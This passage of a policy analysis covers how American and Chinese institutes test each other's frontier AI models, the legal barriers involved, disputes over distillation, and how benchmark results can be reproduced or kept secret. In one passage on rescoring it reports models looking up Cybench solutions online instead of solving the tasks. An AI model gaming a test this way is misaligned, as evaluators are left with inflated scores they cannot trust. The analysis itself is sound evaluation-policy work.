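CAISI made several of these disclosures for GLM-5.2, and a Chinese institute could do the same for a Chinese model. Unless an institute publishes its plan in advance, its choices of benchmarks and runs remain the hardest to check, because it can hide a bad result and also leave it out of the count.

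## What stops evaluators from testing a rival's models before release?

A government that doubts a rival institute's report could test the model itself. American evaluators can often do this once a Chinese model is released, because Chinese developers have published the parameters, or weights, of many of their best models. CAISI, for example, needed no permission from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2. The strongest American models are closed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer them in mainland China, so a Chinese institute that wants to test one has to get around the developer's terms of service.

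Before release, neither side has any publicly known access to the other's models.

| Model | Its own government, before release | The rival's evaluators, before release | The rival's evaluators, after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American | By voluntary agreement | None known | Only against the developer's terms |
| Open-weight American | By voluntary agreement | None known | The whole model |
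| Closed Chinese | Through security assessments of some public services | None known | Through the online service, where foreigners can use it |
| Open-weight Chinese | The same, if the developer also runs a public service | None known | The whole model |

Despite the terms, Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 comparison included closed American models such as o4-mini. But a tester without the developer's consent can lose access at any time and can't ask for the filters to be switched off.

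Open weights don't let foreign evaluators test a model before release, because evaluators get them on the same day as everyone else. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and criminals had access to the model throughout that time.

American evaluators could also lose their advantage if China closes its best models. According to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, Alibaba kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed but announced on 19 July 2026 that Qwen-3.8 would be open. Two days earlier, Xi had endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai, and some newspapers took this as a promise of open models. Alex Colville, who writes the newsletter, noted that the slogan comes from a 2017 policy document and covers sharing any AI research or technology, including chip designs. Beijing could therefore still close its best models. Reuters had reported that Chinese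 leaders were discussing limits on foreign access to some AI products.

Z.ai has held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. If other companies do the same, foreign governments won't be able to download the Chinese models they most need to test.

By mid-September, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to its Claude models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If the accusation is true, an evaluator who tests DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models through an online service could unknowingly test an American model instead. Running a downloaded copy of the model rules that out.

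### What evaluators get from their own developers

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's announcement, developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and the centre can run them in classified facilities. Paying customers get none of this, so even a Chinese institute with a working account could not measure an American model's abilities as thoroughly as CAISI can.

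President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days.

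Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose these partners together so that the partners can strengthen critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The order also rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

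The administration finished the detailed framework on time but released neither the document nor the testing metrics, as Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It would share the criteria and methods only with developers and researchers who needed them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios's reporting. A White House official said that not everything unclassified would be made public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The White House's cyber office was still withholding key documents in November.

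The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. If a Chinese official were told that an American model had passed, the official would therefore not know the questions, the threshold or the score. Americans outside the programme know little more. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

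Some members of Congress want to make the reviews compulsory. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the NSA 30 days to examine a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* also described another Gottheimer bill, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Unless that bill exempts testing, it would stop CAISI from running those models on its own computers.

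China's 2023 Interim Measures already required security assessments and filings before release. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) argued that the Chinese and American governments both want to see powerful models early because enforcement after release may come too late. Carvao warned that without legal limits and clear standards, an American safety review could gradually become a licensing regime. Neither country's system provides for evaluators from the other.

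### American barriers

A developer's own terms of service are the easiest barrier to remove, because the developer can waive them. OpenAI began blocking connections to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company can't get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. A tester who opens an account under a false name breaks a contract and can lose the account. It is unclear whether American prosecutors would treat an unauthorised safety test as a computer crime.

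Export controls are harder to remove because a developer can't waive them. The US Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain countries. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so inviting Chinese testers to California would not avoid the controls. Published technology and software generally fall outside the regulations, which helps explain why open weights cross borders so easily.

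It is less clear how the regulations apply to closed models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A tester who only types questions and reads answers never receives the weights, but it is unsettled when the answers themselves count as controlled technology. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told The Korea Times that the US government had focused on controlling inputs such as chips and was now discovering that it might also have to treat models' outputs as technology transfer.

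According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June 2026 ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

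The order covered allies as well as rivals. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for British testers, even though the UK AI Security Institute had helped attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. The order also put new demands on companies, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

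Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, but the officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order and found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things. A foreign government trying to judge Washington's finding would have had even less evidence than Anthropic did.

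The Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The order lasted 18 days, too short to settle whether export law lets the department control who may use a model over the internet. But any developer planning to admit Chinese testers now knows that the government may try to end the testers' access within hours.

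Anyone sending items covered by the export regulations to an organisation on the Entity List needs a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. The department listed the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in 2019. It added Z.ai in January 2025 and, two months later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs its own platform for testing models.

The list restricts what people send to these organisations, not what they download from them, so it did not stop CAISI from testing GLM-5.2. Helping Z.ai fix the weaknesses CAISI found would be legally riskier. A private report to the company might need a licence if it contained controlled technology, and how the department would treat a safety report is untested.

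### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it had ordered it.

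The agencies said Chinese developers sent requests by several routes to gain unauthorised access and shared bulk-bought subscriptions among teams, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

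China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence.

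The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Global Times acknowledged that the American agencies had said so too. But the ministry's defence of the technique doesn't answer the more specific charge about how the companies got access. That charge rests largely on statements by American agencies and competitors of the accused companies, so outsiders can check little of it. None of the six companies is a state evaluator.

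The dispute still makes testing harder, because a safety test can look a lot like distillation. Britain's AISI sets limits that let its 70-task hacking test use up to 875 million tokens on one model. The agencies had complained of billions of tokens, spread over more than a year and six companies. If a Chinese institute ran a test as large as AISI's, an American developer couldn't tell from the volume alone whether the institute was measuring the model or copying it.

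The usefulness of test transcripts for training a rival's model depends more on the type of test than on its size. A refusal to help with a virus is of very little use, but a long record of a model breaking into a practice network step by step is close to ideal training material. Such a record is also the best evidence of a dangerous ability. Giving Shanghai AI Laboratory access would be especially awkward because it builds models as well as testing them. An institute that only ran tests would have less use for the transcripts, although it could pass them on.

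### Chinese barriers

A foreign evaluator who tests downloaded weights in their own country is largely beyond the reach of Chinese law. Four sets of rules become obstacles when the evaluator wants an unreleased model, a developer's internal records or help from people in China.

| Rules | What they forbid | What is unsettled for AI tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) and related rules | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval, or exporting "important data" without a security assessment | Whether test transcripts or samples of training data are "important" |
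| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Sending state secrets abroad without approval, including secrets about science and technology | Whether officials would classify a model's hacking ability or its flaws |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Obtaining or illegally supplying documents or data related to national security for foreign organisations, even if no spy agency takes part | Whether a record of dangerous abilities is related to national security |
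| Technology export rules | Exporting restricted technology without a licence, or banned technology at all | Whether letting a foreigner test a model counts as exporting it |

The October 2026 proposal by China's commerce ministry to put AI models on its export list could settle part of the last question. The export rules already cover technology that leaves China through economic and technical cooperation as well as through sales, so a joint test would not automatically be exempt. For restricted technologies, a Chinese company needs initial approval before it begins serious negotiations with a foreign partner, so a developer could break the rules before anyone runs a test.

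The three security laws are broad, and officials have wide discretion over what they cover. A Chinese researcher who sent CAISI a transcript of a model attacking a power-grid simulator would have to guess how the state security ministry would view it. Foreign investigators also have reason to be careful. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies for clients, and later fined it about $1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval. Mintz was not testing AI, but its case shows officials can punish unapproved information-gathering without proving espionage.

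Beijing would have grounds to suspect an American evaluator. CAISI's agreements allow other agencies to join its tests, and the NSA decides which American models need closer attention. A senior NSA official said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A Chinese developer that let CAISI test a model before release could not rule out that the NSA would receive what CAISI learned. An American developer would have the same worry about a Chinese state institute sharing its findings with China's security services.

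### Which dangers remain if the visitor sees only scores?

Giving a rival's evaluators access to a model poses several security risks that call for different precautions. The most obvious is theft of the weights. Anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards and keep the copy indefinitely. A related fear is that frontier abilities will reach Chinese military and intelligence systems through Beijing's policy of fusing civilian and military technology. An article in Just Security based its case for government action against distillation on this fear. A tester who can only query the model can't take the weights without breaking into the server, but can still collect the model's answers for distillation.

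Leaked vulnerabilities are a more immediate danger. CAISI's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered weaknesses that the companies later patched, as Carvao noted. A rival's tester who found such a weakness could keep it secret for later use, and the developer might never know. A model that is good at hacking may also find unknown flaws in ordinary software during a test. The American programme gives trusted partners early access so that they can repair such flaws first. Admitting Chinese evaluators during that period would give Chinese hackers the same early access.

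Keeping foreign evaluators out protects the host country's advantage, but it harms the other country's public by leaving its defenders unprepared. Chinese and American banks, for example, will face attacks by people using the other country's models from the day those models are released.

Testing a model's knowledge of weapons can expose dangerous information to both sides. The model may give foreign evaluators a detailed answer about a pathogen, and some of the evaluators' questions are also dangerous to share, because a good test reveals which steps its writers consider hardest. Evaluators who run such a test on a rival's server give the rival those questions. American testers would face this problem if they used the NSA's classified benchmark on a closed Chinese model, but with a downloaded model they can keep the questions on their own machines.

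Most of these dangers shrink if the visitor sees nothing but scores.

| Danger | Visitor holds the weights | Visitor asks questions and reads answers | Visitor sees only scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | High | Low, unless the visitor breaks into the server | Almost none |
| Distillation | High | Rises with the number and length of answers | Almost none |
| Leaked jailbreaks | High | High | Low: the visitor learns that one worked, but not how |
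| Leaked flaws in other software | High | High | Low, if the scores don't identify the software |
| Leaked weapons knowledge | High | High if the filters are off | Low, if questions and answers stay sealed |
| Revealing how capable the model is | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, while pass-or-fail results on 1,000 tasks contain at most 1,000 bits, far too few to rebuild any useful part of the model. But a rival's hackers would learn where to look for weaknesses from a single result showing that an unreleased model can break into a particular type of control system. Publishing only one total for a group of tasks removes most of that risk, but it also makes the result less useful to defenders.

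A test score reveals how capable a model is, and no form of reporting removes that danger. A government that learned months early that a rival's model was much better at hacking than earlier models might speed up its own programme or prepare for an attack. Testing is partly meant to disclose such advances, since a ministry can't prepare for an ability it doesn't know about. Developers also publish many capability scores at release, so an early test mainly reveals them sooner. The argument for secrecy is strongest for results the developer would never have published.

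Fear of theft justifies withholding weights, and often transcripts, but it is a poor reason to withhold all scores. But a visiting evaluator who sees only scores has to trust the host about the model, the questions and the grading. Supervised access and technical methods that hide the weights and questions are meant to give the evaluator more evidence while keeping the rest secret. Some of those methods would still need legal permission. Neither government has publicly said whether a foreign evaluator who sees only a score would need an export licence.

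## Can outsiders reproduce the results?

Once a company releases an open-weight model, foreign governments can check much of what a rival institute wrote about it without asking permission. They can rerun the test by putting the same questions to the same model, cross-check the results by measuring the same ability with different questions, or rescore the model's saved answers.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What agreement shows |
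|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The same model version, questions, prompt, tools, budget and scoring rule | The first tester ran the test competently and reported the score accurately |
| Cross-check | The model, others to compare it with, and a separate set of questions | The finding doesn't depend on one set of questions |
| Rescore | The saved answers or transcripts, the questions and the scoring rule | The first tester graded correctly |

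Rescoring takes the fewest resources, and it can expose problems that a rerun would repeat. CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, for cases where a model had looked up the solution online instead of solving the task. It found three cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3, but none for the DeepSeek or Anthropic models it checked. A rerun with the same internet access might have reproduced the cheating along with GPT-5's score.

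Outsiders can also redo the statistics if a tester publishes enough data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and the analysis code, so a critic who disagrees with one of METR's assumptions can change it and recalculate.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: one matching score, two rankings

CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about how far V4 Pro is behind the leading American models, but they closely agree on at least one score. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the model 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI measured 90.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. This suggests that CAISI had set the model up properly and that DeepSeek had not invented this result, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's other scores are accurate.

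The two test suites share only one other benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, and CAISI's results on it did not match DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. CAISI's set-up tends to lower scores on this benchmark, but it lowered V4 Pro's by about seven points and Opus 4.6's by about two. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro in its own agent software, which may have suited the model unusually well, or CAISI's software may have suited it badly. Running both models in both set-ups would show which explanation is right.

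Most of the disagreement comes from tests that only one side used. CAISI's scores for the two models diverge on some kinds of task and not on others:

| Benchmark | Questions | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% |
| Three mathematics contests, averaged | Public | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79% | 74% |
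| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek also claimed less for the model than CAISI's summary suggests. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's data put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports V4 Pro losing to Opus 4.6 on 13 of the 21 benchmarks with scores for both, eight times by less than two points. DeepSeek's estimate that it trailed the frontier by three to six months was for reasoning. On agent tasks, it wrote that V4 Pro approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations considered DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. The two sides therefore differ by a few months.

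### Contamination or a slanted suite?

One explanation for the pattern is contamination. V4 Pro keeps up with Opus 4.6 on public science and mathematics questions, which may have been in its training data, and falls behind on questions that can't have been. In software engineering, where CAISI used both kinds, V4 Pro trails by 5 points on the public benchmark and 16 on the private one. This could happen without any cheating by DeepSeek, because copies of public questions spread across the web.

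Two results count against this explanation. V4 Pro trails by 14 points on the hacking benchmark even though that benchmark is public. DeepSeek also reported that the model scored 95.2% on a mathematics contest held in February 2026, about two months before the model's release, so the questions had little time to enter the training data. That score is close to the model's scores on the older contests CAISI used, so its mathematical ability is probably real.

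The other explanation is that CAISI's suite favours American models. CAISI built PortBench and the hacking benchmark itself and decided how much each test counts. It gave equal weight to five domains, so the abstract puzzles, the only benchmark in their domain, count as much as all three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 4.8 points if all nine benchmarks count equally, and by 7.7 if the five domains do. CAISI didn't simply average the scores, but the example shows how much the weighting can matter.

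A Chinese critic could also question whether the private test questions stayed private. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, where DeepSeek could not see the test. Closed American models usually run on servers that their developers or cloud partners control, so testing them means sending the questions to those servers. CAISI acknowledged that a few third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. There is no evidence that any company trained on them.

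The argument that the test suite is slanted also has weaknesses. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote the abstract puzzles, and V4 Pro scored 17 points lower on them than Opus 4.6. A security evaluator also has good reasons to give hacking and software a lot of weight, whichever country leads in them.

CAISI's scores don't show whether the gap comes from contamination or from the models having different strengths, because its science and mathematics questions are all public and its private tests are all puzzles or long software tasks. Someone would have to run the missing kinds of test. If V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on newly written science and mathematics questions, contamination would be the better explanation. If it kept up on those questions but still trailed on long software tasks, both public and private, the gap would reflect what each model is good at. Rerunning the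 tests would not then settle how much each skill should count, because that is a matter of judgement.

### How CAISI turns scores into a ranking

CAISI ranks models using the item response formula p = σ(θ − δ), where p is the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Tasks that only the best models solve get a high difficulty, and models that solve them get a high ability.

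The odds of success are p/(1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δ, and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The formula therefore holds only if a stronger model's odds exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task.

CAISI stretched the scale so that a lead of 400 points means 10 times the odds. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times V4 Pro's. (CAISI's rule of thumb in May, three times the odds for every 200 points, is rounded down from 3.16 and would give 12.5.)

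Fourteen times the odds doesn't mean 14 times as many solved tasks:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 43% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

On a test with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%. Those scores are similar to their actual results on PortBench (44% and 78%) and ARC-AGI-2 (46% and 79%).

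A single ability score also hides differences in what models are good at. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so the formula gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds on every task. Yet V4 Pro beat it on four of the nine benchmarks, by one to five points. Some of those wins may be luck, but three of the four are in mathematics, which suggests that one number doesn't describe both models well.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise the more general concern that the standard tools of item response theory were designed for human exams. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. CAISI's ranking of V4 Pro used 35 models and the simplest version of the method, which has fewer quantities to estimate but assumes that every task separates strong models from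 weak ones equally well.

The method could make replication cheaper, because an outsider who knows which tasks are most informative can skip the rest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites work by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. A small institute could rerun a test of that size even if it couldn't afford the full set.

### Which differences are real?

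The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap more than about twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This calculation treats the two errors as independent, so it usually overstates the uncertainty a little if both models answered the same questions.

CAISI published standard errors for GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro in July:

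| Comparison with V4 Pro | Lead in points | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on PortBench | 34.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

GPT-5.5's lead on PortBench is clearly real, but its lead on FrontierScience could be luck. On the seven benchmarks where CAISI reported error estimates for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, none of the differences between the two models passes the test, so GLM-5.2's narrow wins are weak evidence that it is the better model.

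CAISI gave no standard error for Opus 4.6 on PortBench. If it was about 4 points, as it was for the later Opus 4.8, then Opus 4.6's 16-point lead over V4 Pro is 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. The lead is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points.

The same check works on the overall scale, where CAISI gave 95% intervals. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, plus or minus 40, so its odds are between 11 and 18 times as high. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, plus or minus 54, so CAISI's data don't firmly establish that V4 Pro is the better model.

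GLM-5.2's two scores on the exploit benchmark, 21.4% from CAISI alone and 24% from UK AISI and CAISI together, are also too close to show whether they really differ. If both scores have a standard error of 0.9 points, the difference is almost exactly twice its own standard error, and the rounding of the 24% could put it above or below that mark. By contrast, Kimi K3 clearly trailed the leading American models in the joint test, scoring 32% against their average of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

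Chance has little effect on the eight-month estimate. Between GPT-5, the model CAISI matched with V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5, released about eight months later, the American frontier rose by very roughly 57 points a month. V4 Pro's margin of error is 28 points, or about half a month of that progress. Changing the tests or their weights could move the estimate much further, and standard errors don't account for that. NIST itself has warned, in guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions and give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

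### What other testers found

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Both open-weight models in the new comparison, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, were Chinese.

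V4 Pro did better on UK AISI's short tasks than on its long ones. It matched Opus 4.5 on 70 separate hacking tasks, but in the simulated attack on a company network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best model at hacking even then. UK AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and it couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It also said it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it had not tuned its set-up for them.

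Epoch AI, an American research organisation, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It arrives at such figures by comparing the release dates of models with similar scores on its index. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.05, just above the 144.92 of OpenAI's o4-mini, released that April. Individual scores can be very uncertain, however. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ran from about 140 to 153, wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.2, then one of the best American models.

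| Source | Chinese models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro, reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro, network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |

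METR's older results also showed DeepSeek behind, with its mid-2025 models about as capable as frontier models from late 2024, according to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary. Artificial Analysis's index, which The Decoder compared with CAISI's chart, also shows American models ahead, by a fairly steady margin.

CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore towards the high end of the range but isn't an outlier. The closest agreement is on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which CAISI and UK AISI both found comparable to Opus 4.6's, using different short tasks. An official in Beijing could object that Britain is an American ally and that the two institutes work together. Epoch is outside government, but *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that Epoch's index uses a statistical method similar in spirit to CAISI's, so the two could share an error. DeepSeek's admission that it trails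 is harder for Beijing to dismiss, because the company had good reason to claim a smaller gap.

The British results differ more from CAISI's on price. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost at $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. CAISI had compared V4 Pro with the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini and found savings of at most 53%.

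CAISI's political findings have also been cross-checked. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), published in October 2026 for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five language settings. It scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. CAISI had found the same language effect in Kimi K2 Thinking using its own questions.

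Ozerov also found differences among models from the same country. Some Chinese models criticised their government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the party's narratives. Forcing models to answer yes or no changed some results substantially and made the models more likely to reason about which answer was expected. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally made its answers less pro-China. A rerun that changed the language, the answer format or the supposed user could therefore produce different results even if both testers were honest.

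Readers can partly rescore the Vals AI results. The site shows sample answers and lets visitors count refusals as neutral, count them as pro-China or leave them out. But Ozerov judged praise of the Chinese government from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective", which a Chinese evaluator would reject. With the full set of answers, that evaluator could grade them by another standard and show how much the ranking changes. Because the questions were about China, the study can't show whether American models favour Washington.

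### Chinese reruns of American scores

No Chinese state evaluator is known to have published an attempt to reproduce an American developer's scores. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have tested American models, but mainly to compare them with other models or assess their risks.

For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek ran Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two tests of very long documents so that all the models had the same configuration. Opus 4.6 won both, scoring 92.9% on the first against 83.5% for V4 Pro and 76.3% for Gemini. DeepSeek left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer a large share of the queries. Publishing a result that favoured an American competitor adds to DeepSeek's credibility, but the company didn't say whether its figures matched the American developers' own.

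The restrictions on closed models explain only part of this absence. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, so a Chinese institute could download it, rerun OpenAI's published tests and report any differences without anyone's permission. CAISI routinely does this with Chinese models to check its set-up. A Chinese institute that did the same would show foreign readers how well it tests.

### Results that outsiders can't repeat

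Checking a claimed gap between two countries' models requires reproducing the scores on both sides, and a Chinese evaluator can often reproduce only the Chinese model's score. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI's capability scores for American models came from versions that the public can't use. Even if Z.ai repeated CAISI's public tests on GLM-5.2 and got identical scores, it couldn't check how far ahead GPT-5.5 was.

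The developer of a closed model can also withdraw it, or update the model or its filters without notice, so a rerun that gives different results may have tested a different system. The safeguards around a hosted open-weight model can change in the same way, so a test of the hosted service shows only how it behaved that day.

A tester without enough computers cannot run a large model even if its weights are open. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ASPI noted that developers could not run it on their own devices. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load. A smaller country's institute might have to rent access from a hosting company and then trust that company to run the right version.

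Outsiders can't exactly rerun a test with private questions unless the owner shares them or lets someone else supervise the test. DeepSeek can't reproduce the PortBench result, which was a major reason for its lower ranking, but it could write similar tasks as a cross-check.

Outsiders also can't rerun a test they don't know about. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, written by someone who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recounts that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. Outsiders could download R1 and test it themselves during that time, but they couldn't compare their findings with CAISI's.

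## Can test questions stay secret while the results are checked?

If CAISI published the questions in PortBench, its private software test, DeepSeek could check the result, but the questions would then get into later models' training data and make their scores unreliable. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models, and another that found leaks inflated larger models' scores more than smaller models'.

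Even unpublished questions can leak when an evaluator sends them to a closed model through the developer's service. The developer may promise not to keep a record of them, but outsiders can't easily check that it doesn't. Publishing questions about weapons or hacking could also spread dangerous knowledge.

Hiding the questions protects the test, but the reader can then learn very little from a score alone. A score of 60% might come from hard or trivial questions, and the answer key might be correct or faulty. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes results on private questions as "information-free in a vacuum". Such results become useful once the reader can compare two models on the same hidden questions or learn something about the questions themselves.

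### Committing first and showing a sample later

The easiest remedy is a commitment. Before the run, the evaluator uses a hash function to compute a code for each file and gives the codes to the rival. The files contain the questions and answers, the scoring rules, the prompts and budget, and the planned analysis. Changing one comma in a file changes its code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. The evaluator adds a long random number to each file before computing its code. Otherwise the rival could guess the contents of a short file, such as a list of answers, and check the guess by computing its code.

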